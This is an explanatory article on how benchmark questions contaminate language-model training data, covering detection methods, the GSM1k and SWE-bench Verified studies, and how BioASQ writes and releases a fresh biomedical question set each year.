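# Yearly challenge test sets as contamination-resistant benchmarks for language models

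## How test questions reach training data and how a yearly challenge avoids it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Researchers compare models using tests called benchmarks. Most benchmarks are static, meaning that their makers publish the questions once and everybody reuses them unchanged for years. But developers train language models on a large part of the public web, where these questions are also published. A model may therefore answer correctly because the question and its answer were in its training data. Contamination is the usual name for the presence in a model's training data of test questions, their answers or the texts the questions are based on.

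Yearly challenges, also known as shared tasks, can avoid this contamination. Organisers release a new test each year, research groups run their systems on it, and the organisers score the answers. BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering competition, has run since 2012. Its main test in 2026 had 280 new questions (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of BioASQ 2026*). If a few assumptions hold, a model whose training ended before the organisers released those questions cannot have learned them.

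### From the web to the training data

Developers first train a language model on a pre-training corpus, a large body of text taken mostly from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and many facts. It can also learn to reproduce passages word for word, especially those that occur many times in the corpus.

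*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined one such corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4). Its makers filtered the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed lines without closing punctuation, documents of fewer than five sentences and pages that a language detector did not recognise as English, but none of these filters targeted test questions. About 365 million documents remained, with 156 billion tokens. Google's patent site supplied more text than any other website, and Wikipedia, newspapers and open-access scientific publishers also ranked high.

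According to Dodge and colleagues, a test gets into a web snapshot in one of two ways. Its makers may have built it from text that was already online, such as film reviews, or somebody may have uploaded the finished test, for instance to the code-hosting site GitHub. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that copies then spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, which makes it hard for developers to exclude them all. Research papers also quote sample questions. In *Benchmark Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Xu, Guan and colleagues (2024) also mention tutorials that work through the problems and GitHub threads that discuss them. Developers can filter out exact copies fairly easily, but the filter will usually miss a tutorial written in somebody's own words.

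Test questions can also enter a model's training data after pre-training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on worked examples of tasks, which they often make from existing datasets. In *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task*, Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) gathered 566 reports on 91 datasets, and 317 of the reports record contamination of a test set. Most of the contaminated corpora come from web crawls. Contributors also found two programming tests in The Stack, a collection of code from GitHub, and part of a translation benchmark in xP3, a collection of prompts made from older datasets. Contamination can also happen after a model's release, if researchers send test questions to a commercial model and its provider trains on what users send. Anthropic lists the training data for its 2026 model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as public internet text,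 public and private datasets, text from other models and possibly some user data, such as feedback and material that users have explicitly allowed it to use.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contain nothing new. C4 cannot include any page from after April 2019 because of how it was constructed. For a commercial model, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives two dates, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". These can differ in principle because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a corpus may contain little about its last months. Only the training data cutoff matters for contamination, because a single page from those months is enough to leak a question.

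### Question with answer, question alone, source text alone

Leaks are most damaging when they include both a question and its answer. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the reference outputs of several text-generation tests and found between 1.87% and 24.88% of them, depending on the test. They consider a test with leaked outputs unsuitable for evaluation, because a model can copy the output instead of doing the task. Such copying is memorisation in the strict sense, which means answering a test question by recalling that question and its answer from training.

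A corpus may also contain the question without the answer. A model trained on it has no answer to copy but has seen the wording, and Dodge and colleagues caution that this can distort results when the model gets few or no examples of the task beforehand. Every yearly challenge has a period when only the questions are available, because entrants receive them some time before the organisers publish the gold answers (the reference answers that experts wrote or approved).

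In source-text contamination, the corpus holds the document behind a question but neither the question nor its gold answer. Dodge and colleagues found this in QNLI, a test in which the model must decide whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a given question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. BioASQ could be contaminated in the same way, because its answers rest on articles in PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature, and a model may have trained on those articles. Whether this is a problem depends on the test's purpose. Prior knowledge, meaning facts from training that the model applies to a question it has not seen, should count in a test of how much medicine a model knows, but not in a test of how well it reads an unfamiliar passage.

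Xu and colleagues use a finer scale with four levels. The "label level" covers a question with its answer, the "data level" a question alone, the "semantic level" text on the same topic or from the same source, and the "information level" facts about the test, such as how often each answer is correct. Complete copies do the most harm on this scale and are the easiest to detect. Related text does less harm but is much harder to find or exclude.

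### Looking for contamination after the fact

Someone who has the training corpus can search it for test questions. The standard check is n-gram overlap, which looks for runs of n consecutive words that a question shares with the corpus. A question shorter than n words contains no such runs. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words, while the developers of Google's PaLM used runs of eight and a threshold of 70% overlap.

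The thresholds are set by convention. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses strings of 50 characters and classes an item as clean if fewer than 20% of its strings occur in the corpus, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between. Rewording a question defeats all of these checks. *CoreEval* (2025) cites work in which string matching missed paraphrased test questions, and a fairly small model of 13 billion parameters overfitted the benchmarks until it scored about as well as GPT-4. Most developers of commercial models also keep their corpora private, so outsiders cannot search them.

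A second family of methods uses the model's token probabilities. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, introduced Min-K% Prob, which averages the log probabilities of the least probable k% of tokens in a text (k = 20 worked best). An unseen text usually contains a few words that the model gives a low probability, so a high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

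Shi and colleagues tested this on 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards and 394 much older pages. The average AUC was 0.72. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random seen text above a random unseen one, and guessing gives 0.5. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested such detectors on models of up to 12 billion parameters trained on a public corpus, and in most settings the detectors barely beat guessing. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared held-out Wikipedia text with newer Wikipedia text. The model had trained on neither, but Min-K% still separated them, apparently because they came from different periods. Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff can run into the same problem, because old and new questions may also differ in topic or difficulty.

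Likelihood is a weak signal of whether a model was trained on a text, because one page has little effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes another difficulty. An unseen text can overlap heavily with the training data because ordinary language is so repetitive, while a lightly edited copy of a training text no longer matches the original.

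The third approach requires only querying the model. Deng and colleagues hide either one wrong option of a multiple-choice question or a key word in the question, such as "fortune" in a question about where fortune cookies originated, and ask the model to restore it. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of an arbitrary wrong option, so a match suggests that the model has seen the item. To check the method, Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on the test questions of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and its rate of exact matches rose to nearly 100%. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applies the probe to 513 MMLU questions but counts a match if the model reproduces at least half the tokens of the hidden option. This looser criterion will catch imperfect recall, and presumably some lucky guesses too. BioASQ questions have no answer options, so only the key-word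 version can be used on them.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents another detection method, this one with a statistical guarantee. The order of questions in most tests is arbitrary, so a model that was not trained on the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. If the evaluator makes m shuffles and the model assigns b of them a higher probability than the published order, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1); with 99 shuffles and b = 0, it is 0.01. In a trial with a model of 1.4 billion parameters, a more efficient version of the test reliably detected sets of about 1,000 questions that had occurred ten or more times in the training data. The paper's audit of four public models found little sign of pervasive contamination. The test requires that the whole file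 entered the corpus in its original order, so it would not detect a few questions quoted on a forum.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that all of these methods can find contamination that has already happened but cannot certify that a benchmark will stay clean. Regularly replacing the questions helps prevent contamination, but it requires ongoing work.

### The yearly challenge before language models

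Yearly challenges are much older than the problem of test questions reaching language models' training data. In 1992 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held the first Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), with two tasks, two gigabytes of text and 50 search topics, according to NIST's *A Brief History of TREC*. NIST's *About TREC* describes the procedure. NIST hands out documents and questions, entrants run their own systems and return ranked lists of documents, NIST judges the results, and a workshop closes the cycle. Because NIST judges the results after entrants submit them, no complete answer key exists while the systems are running. The European counterpart, CLEF, began as a cross-language track at TREC in 1997, became an independent event in 2000 and has been the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum since 2010, according to Ferro's *What Happened in CLEF...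 For a While?* (2019). BioASQ 2026 was one of its labs. The founders of these series wanted common material on which to compare systems, and they made their test collections available for reuse. New test questions were a by-product of the yearly cycle, and once published, each year's test becomes a static benchmark like any other.

### The freshness argument and its five assumptions

Let r be the date on which a question first becomes public, and let T be the end of all the model's training, including fine-tuning and any later updates. The question is fresh for that model if

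r > T

If nobody outside the organising team had a question before its release date r, and a developer stopped gathering training data at an earlier date T, the model cannot have memorised that question. Shi and colleagues used the same reasoning to label their newer Wikipedia pages as unseen. The model may or may not have memorised a question released before T. Freshness depends on both the question and the model, so a test that is fresh for today's models will not be fresh for their successors.

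During the competition, the short deadline provides much of the protection against contamination. Entrants have to answer soon after the test is released, so they must use models that already exist, whatever cutoffs the developers have stated, although a provider could in theory update a hosted model in the meantime. Anyone who later runs the same test on a newer model loses that protection and has to rely on the developer's stated cutoff.

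The argument rests on five assumptions.

1. The organisers have newly written the questions. If they borrow an item from an old exam or a website, r is the date of the earlier publication. BioASQ states that biomedical experts construct all of its questions.

2. The questions stay private until the test. An organiser who tries out a draft question on a commercial model has already sent it to that model's provider. Releasing the test in batches, as BioASQ does, keeps the later questions private while the earlier ones are in use.

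3. The evaluator knows the model's real training cutoff, and it precedes the release. The date must cover every stage of training. A developer's stated cutoff may be wrong or may leave out late fine-tuning, and frequently refreshed tests give researchers a way to check it.

4. No near-copies of the questions are already online. Two people can ask the same thing independently, and a new question may closely resemble one in an old forum thread. Recent publication alone does not make a test set clean, as *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports experiments in which masked or otherwise altered copies of test items raised scores almost as much as clean data from the same domain. Some researchers count even a translation as contamination, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025). Dates cannot secure this assumption; someone has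 to search.

5. The system cannot look up the answers during the test. The inequality concerns training and places no limit on what a system finds online while it works. In BioASQ 2026, finding relevant PubMed articles was part of the task, and most entrants combined document search with models such as GPT-5, Gemini or Claude. The assumption therefore has to permit source documents and exclude the gold answers. That is easier to satisfy on the day of the test than a year later, when the answers are public and someone reruns the questions on a model with web access.

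BioASQ's 2026 test is fresh for Claude Fable 5 but not for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2. BioASQ scheduled the test to start in March 2026, with new questions every two weeks. On that schedule, the last of the four batches came out no later than mid-May. Fable 5 has a training data cutoff of January 2026, before any of the 280 questions were released. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Fable 5.2, so its training data may or may not include the questions. Even for Fable 5, the conclusion depends heavily on the third assumption. Anthropic released that model on June 9, 2026, after the last batch, so an evaluator has to trust the January date. An evaluator would not need that trust for a model that anyone could download in February 2026.

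## MMLU, GSM8K and other fixed tests that leaked

Most tests that developers cite when they release a model are static, and copies of the older ones have been online for years. *Infini-gram mini*, a system for searching very large corpora, gives the broadest count of these copies. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of web pages for training language models, it found 27.7% of the questions sampled from MMLU, 16.2% of those from its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. These copies do not necessarily inflate scores, because a model may ignore or forget a copy, or may be able to answer the question without it.

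### Searching a whole corpus

DCLM-baseline holds about 17 terabytes of text, far too much to reread for every question, so Infini-gram mini builds an index first. The index is based on a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase therefore sit next to each other, like words with the same first letters in a dictionary. A full suffix array is several times the size of the corpus, so Infini-gram mini uses a compressed version, the FM-index. It keeps only every 32nd entry and a rearranged copy of the text from which the program can work out the rest. To count a phrase, the program matches it from the last character backwards, narrowing the block of candidates at each step. The size of the final block is the number of occurrences. The index is 44% of the size of the corpus, and a count takes seconds.

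The researchers sampled up to 1,000 questions from each test and called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its 50-character strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The strings can come from different documents, so a question can match by chance. A language model therefore reviewed the dirty questions. In DCLM-baseline, it judged only 1% of them to be false matches. For 82.6% of the dirty questions, the corpus had the correct answer beside the question in the test's own format.

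Share of questions that are dirty, in per cent, according to *Infini-gram mini*:

| Test | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 | Web crawl, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 5.9 | 16.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
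| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

MMLU's contamination rate doubled between the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and ARC-Challenge's rose more than twentyfold. Age is only part of the reason, because DCLM-baseline is also about 13 times as large and draws on a decade of crawls. The January 2025 crawl is newer than both but contains fewer MMLU questions than DCLM-baseline. SQuAD's rate rose from 2.7% to 33.0% between two crawls a month apart, so a single crawl is a poor guide to how much of a test appears in training data drawn from many crawls. The effect of time is easier to see in newer tests. OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, too late for the Pile, and by January 2025 one question in 18 was dirty. Three of the 30 questions in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, were also dirty.

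*An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) had already reported similar figures using a different method. Li and colleagues searched the web for each question joined to its correct answer, then checked whether Common Crawl had indexed the matching pages. They found that 29.1% of MMLU and 28.7% of ARC-Challenge had leaked. The two methods give very different results for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short description. Li and colleagues found that 12.4% of it had leaked, while Infini-gram mini found no dirty questions in any corpus. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues allowed small differences in wording and Infini-gram mini does not.

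Leakage depended heavily on how the test makers got their questions. MMLU's makers collected exam questions from documents that were already online. People wrote WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, from scratch, and Li and colleagues found just 1.1% of it online. Its rate rose by 0.2 percentage points between crawls from 2017–2020 and crawls from 2020–2023, while the rates for some exam-based tests rose by as much as 21 points. This is encouraging for yearly challenges whose organizers write their own questions, at least with regard to near-verbatim copies.

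In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for test problems restated in different words. They covered all of its fine-tuning data and 1% of its pre-training data. A neural network converted each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts of similar meaning, and a language model then judged whether the closest matches set the same task. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The check used for GPT-3, which looks for overlaps of 13 words, would have removed 0.1% of the MBPP equivalents and 6.1% of the Codeforces ones.

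The definition behind these figures is broad, covering any training item that sets the same task or a more general one. One of the MBPP matches is a function for flattening a nested list, which must appear in many Python tutorials. Some people would consider training on such items to be learning to program rather than contamination. But the same search also found a clear leak, with nearly half the test questions of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appearing word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

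### GSM8K and its twin

The most direct way to find out whether leaks have raised scores is to write a similar test that has never been public. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. The data company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check them, and did not allow anyone to use a language model.

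Zhang and colleagues built GSM1k to match GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new problem that took as many. A second person then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team dropped the problem if their answers differed. Finally, the team discarded problems until the answers in GSM1k were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with big numbers.

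They then tested how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but one of them, GPT-2, is weak evidence because it solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either.

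Accuracy in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues' tests between April and July 2024:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2 | 84.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4 | 90.0 | −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
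| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size, and the Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 3.8 points higher on GSM1k. Sampling error alone can produce gaps of two or three points, so consistency within a family is better evidence than any single model's result.

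The strongest models may have kept their scores on the new problems because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the problems. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for just one of its models. Even the models whose scores dropped had learned something. Phi-2 lost six points but still solved half of the new problems.

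The gaps can also have causes other than leaked questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, as a rough sign of whether it had trained on it. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the drop was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, a model tuned for mathematics, fell by 7.2 points although it gave the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data but showed almost no gap. Even without a leak, a developer can fit a model to a test by training on similar problems or by keeping whichever version scores best on it.

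GSM1k was never completely private. To test commercial models, the team had to send them the questions and trust the providers not to train on them. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used GSM1k, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025. The company has also posted the questions online as its *gsm1k* dataset, so GSM1k is now a static benchmark like GSM8K.

### When does a copy raise the score?

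Few tests have a twin, so researchers usually split the existing questions into those that overlap with the training data and those that do not. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define the estimated performance gain as the model's score on the whole test minus its score on the clean questions alone. If a share c of the questions is contaminated, this works out as

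gain = c × (score on contaminated questions − score on clean questions)

If half the questions are contaminated, and a model gets 70% of those right and 50% of the others, contamination raises its overall score by an estimated 10 points, from 50% to 60%.

Singh and colleagues applied this to 13 tests and seven models. The largest of Meta's first Llama models gained an estimated 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and 18 points on the programming test HumanEval. On two common-sense tests, COPA and SIQA, up to about half the questions overlapped with the training data, but no model gained measurably. The Pythia models gained nothing from overlaps with GSM8K either, perhaps because they were too weak to use them. Larger models usually gained more, except on tests where they already did well. In a study by Li and colleagues, models scored up to 14 points higher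 on the leaked part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam, but hardly any higher on the leaked part of MMLU.

Some developers have concluded from their own overlap checks that contamination barely affects their results. Singh and colleagues think many of these checks missed the copies that matter, because they looked for runs of words that were too long or ignored text that occurred only once. If anything, their own method will tend to overestimate the effect, because for each model and test they chose the contamination threshold that made the gain most statistically significant. Comparing contaminated questions with clean ones also cannot show that contamination caused the gain, since questions that people copy around the web may be easier or more familiar than the rest.

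Experiments that plant test questions in the training data avoid that problem. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on data that included questions from seven multiple-choice tests. A model with 774 million parameters answered 49% of the questions correctly when the training data contained no copies of them, 65% with four copies of each and 96% with 144. Those models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. Many developers now use at least ten times as many, and the extra text removes the effect. In a small model trained on 15 times the standard amount, 12 copies made no measurable difference.

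Bordt and colleagues also inserted four copies of several tests partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a much larger model. Its scores rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after it trained on clean text for 13% of the remaining schedule. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-scale experiment and also found forgetting, although 144 copies still had a measurable effect after long training on clean text.

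Models need to see more copies of a question to memorise it when the answer is a written solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, put between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, in the training data of small models. Ten copies or fewer had almost no effect on scores, while around 100 raised them close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero. These models had at most 344 million parameters and could not solve MATH problems on their own, so they could only answer from memory. A model that can partly solve a problem might benefit more from a partly memorised solution.

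Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that the advantage a model gains from leaked test questions can return after it seems to have been lost. They put five copies of GSM8K and MBPP near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. Both sets of models then received the kind of further training that developers use before release, with clean questions of the same type, and the contaminated models pulled ahead again, in most cases by two to four points. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the advantage appeared only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, it also appeared on two tests that had not leaked. One of those, GSM-Plus, consists of edited GSM8K problems, so the gain there may partly reflect memory of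 the leaked questions.

The most important result for yearly challenges comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a test built on short mystery stories and similar puzzles. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen, but it did not rise on a different set of detective puzzles. The model seems to have learned to answer MuSR questions specifically, which the researchers call shallow generalisation. Mixing in copies at a realistic rate, about four in every 10,000 training items, still raised accuracy on the unseen questions by 10 to 11 points.

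This evidence has weaknesses. Olmo 3 scored barely above chance on the detective puzzles, which makes it hard to tell whether its general reasoning had improved. The researchers also took their realistic rate from the programming tests and found no natural copies of MuSR. Still, if the effect is real, new questions do not remove it. GSM1k imitates GSM8K closely, so a model that had learned the patterns in GSM8K would presumably do well on both and show no gap. The same could happen with a yearly test that keeps its format and publishes its old questions.

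### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI, the main sponsor of the static benchmark SWE-bench Verified, dropped it over contamination. The original SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs reported in 12 public Python projects. A fix counts if it passes the project's own tests, which the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers select 500 of the problems and published them as SWE-bench Verified, which quickly became the usual measure of programming ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

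The first issue is faulty tests, which have nothing to do with leaks. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts and judged 59.4% of them faulty. Some of the hidden tests required a particular function name not given in the bug report, and others checked for features it did not include, so a good programmer would fail these problems.

Faulty problems also made the contamination easier to notice. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had introduced it around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorized details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash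 each reproduced details of some original fixes. Gemini gave one fix in full, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID. These are selected examples, and OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall.

Infini-gram mini found only one contaminated question in 500 for SWE-bench. However, it searched web pages for the bug reports, while the fixes are in public code repositories that many developers use for training. A low overlap count is therefore weak evidence that a test is clean if the answers are somewhere the search did not cover.

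To estimate how much this matters for the ranking, *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it judged contaminated and recalculated the ten best results on SWE-bench Verified. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value. For bugs that take a programmer one to four hours, all ten fell by more than 20%, and for easier bugs by less than 10%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test with generally harder problems, the largest fall was 55.9%. *BenchChecker* concluded that models rely more on memory as tasks get harder, which fits what Zhang and colleagues suspected about strong models and easy arithmetic.

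Models can also seem to recall more than they do, because a good programmer can guess a lot about a familiar project. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named the correct files in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and up to 53% of comparable cases from outside the test, so only the difference between those figures points to contamination.

### The case for keeping a fixed test

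OpenAI moved to another static benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning produced fewer and weaker signs of recall. Anthropic kept the old benchmark but, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), screened three versions of SWE-bench for problems that its Claude Opus 4.7 model seemed to have memorised and left those out of the headline scores. SWE Atlas is a compromise that combines existing public code with new task descriptions written by experts. The paper reports that successful models mostly wrote their own solutions instead of reproducing the originals. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that test "Flawed", but the research institute still runs 484 of its tasks on new models.

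A good reason to keep using fixed tests is that when two models answer the same questions, a difference in their scores cannot come from one model getting harder questions. Zhang and colleagues needed several rounds of matching to make one new test comparable with one old test, and the new test may still be slightly too easy. Without such matching, a rise in scores from one year's questions to the next could mean better models or easier questions.

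Scores on a fixed test are not fully comparable across years either, because its questions keep spreading. A model from 2026 is more likely to have been trained on GSM8K than one from 2022, so part of any improvement between them may come from having seen the questions. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI gave it up, and the company could no longer tell how much of the gain came from better programming. Anthropic left out memorised problems, which reduces the inflation but also makes models harder to compare, since each new model may have memorised different ones.

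## How BioASQ writes, runs and releases a new test each year

BioASQ replaces its questions every year, so it loses the main advantage of a fixed test, which is that everybody answers the same questions. It began in October 2012 as a two-year project funded by the European Union, and its first competition ran from March to September 2013. Tsatsaronis, Balikas and colleagues (2015) describe that competition's two tasks in *An overview of the BIOASQ large-scale biomedical semantic indexing and question answering competition*. In Task a, programs labelled new biomedical articles by subject, and in Task b they used the biomedical literature to answer questions. Twelve teams entered Task a and three entered Task b. Task a has since ended, while Task b had 45 teams in 2026.

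### Writing the questions

Researchers at European universities, hospitals and research institutes write the questions. They ask about things they needed to find out in their own work, for instance in research or diagnosis. There were ten of these experts at the start, and by 2023, 21 had contributed, seven of them much more than the rest (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023, *BioASQ-QA*). *Tutorials and Guidelines* (Malakasiotis, Androutsopoulos and colleagues, 2013), which BioASQ's 2026 instructions still cite, required each expert to write at least 50 questions, with at least ten of each type.

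| Type | Example | Exact answer | Number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Do CpG islands colocalise with transcription start sites? | yes or no | 65 |
| Factoid | Which virus is best known as the cause of infectious mononucleosis? | one name, number or short phrase | 71 |
| List | Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors? | several names | 71 |
| Summary | What is the treatment of infectious mononucleosis? | none | 73 |

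Every question also needs an "ideal answer", a paragraph like one an expert would write for a colleague. Entrants' ideal answers can be up to 200 words long.

A question has to make sense on its own and clearly concern biomedicine. A PubMed search for it should find roughly 10 to 60 articles. Experts avoid questions to which the literature gives no answer or conflicting answers.

Because BioASQ questions must have published answers, a model can easily have seen the source text in training or learned the answer elsewhere. The mononucleosis question is an extreme case, because any medical textbook names the Epstein–Barr virus as the cause.

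The experts work in an online annotation tool. An expert enters a question, chooses search terms and their synonyms, and runs a PubMed search. From the results, the expert picks useful articles and highlights snippets, which are passages of one or more whole sentences that help answer the question. If there is not enough material, the expert revises the search, and drops the question if that does not help. The expert then enters the exact answer, with as many synonyms as possible, and writes the ideal answer. Both must come from the snippets, not personal experience, so anyone can check a gold answer against its sources.

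In its first years, BioASQ required experts to find every relevant article, which turned out to be unrealistic. Since 2016, they have needed to find only enough articles to answer the question with confidence. Experts and entrants also now use only titles and abstracts, not full articles.

During its first six years, BioASQ gave a small share of the questions to a second expert, who searched independently. Krithara and colleagues report that the two experts' articles and snippets matched poorly, with an average F1 score (a measure of overlap explained below) of less than 50%, but their ideal answers were very similar. A gold list of articles therefore depends a lot on who did the search, much more than a gold answer does.

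The 2013 rules predate chatbots, so they do not cover whether an expert may use one to polish a draft. Doing so could leak the question.

### Two days for each batch

BioASQ released its 280 questions for 2026 in four batches of 80, 80, 60 and 60. Its *Task 14B Guidelines* scheduled the first batch for March 18 at 10:00 GMT and the others for April 1, 15 and 29. Each batch takes two days and has three phases.

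In Phase A, entrants receive the questions and have 24 hours to find up to ten relevant articles and ten snippets for each question. In Phase A+, which runs during the same 24 hours, entrants answer the questions using whatever their own systems have found. On Thursday at 11:00, an hour after both phases close, the organisers release the articles and snippets that the experts chose. This starts Phase B, in which entrants have another 24 hours to answer the same questions and may use the experts' material and anything else they like.

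The table gives the 2026 numbers from Nentidis and colleagues. Forty-five teams made 821 submissions with 151 systems, and 23 teams took part in all three phases.

| Phase | Entrants receive | Entrants return | Teams | Systems | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | questions | articles and snippets | 34 | 100 | 261 |
| A+ | questions | answers | 28 | 81 | 241 |
| B | questions and the experts' articles and snippets | answers | 36 | 112 | 319 |

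The order of the phases matters because the experts' material always contains enough information to work out the exact answer. If the organisers released it on Wednesday, entrants could copy its list of articles in Phase A and would not have to depend on their own searches in Phase A+. The organisers keep the gold answers private until Phase B is over.

Comparing a system's results in the two answer phases also shows how much it loses by having to search for itself. Before BioASQ added Phase A+ in 2024, entrants always had the experts' material when they wrote their answers, whereas somebody who asks a chatbot a medical question has no expert to pick out the right articles first.

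Entrants run their own systems, so the organisers cannot see whether a person has corrected the output. Checking 80 questions within the 24-hour limit would be laborious, but a determined team could probably do it. The limit protects much better against contamination than against manual correction.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose an expert writes the factoid question "Mutations in which gene cause cystic fibrosis?" The gold answer is CFTR, and the expert adds the gene's full name, "cystic fibrosis transmembrane conductance regulator", as a synonym. A system may return up to five names, ranked from most to least likely. If it returns SLC26A9 and then CFTR, it scores 1/2 because the correct answer is second. It would score 1 if CFTR were first, 1/5 if it were fifth and 0 if it were missing.

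BioASQ averages these scores over all n factoid questions in a batch. The result is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), where rᵢ is the position of the first correct name for question i:

MRR = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ) / n

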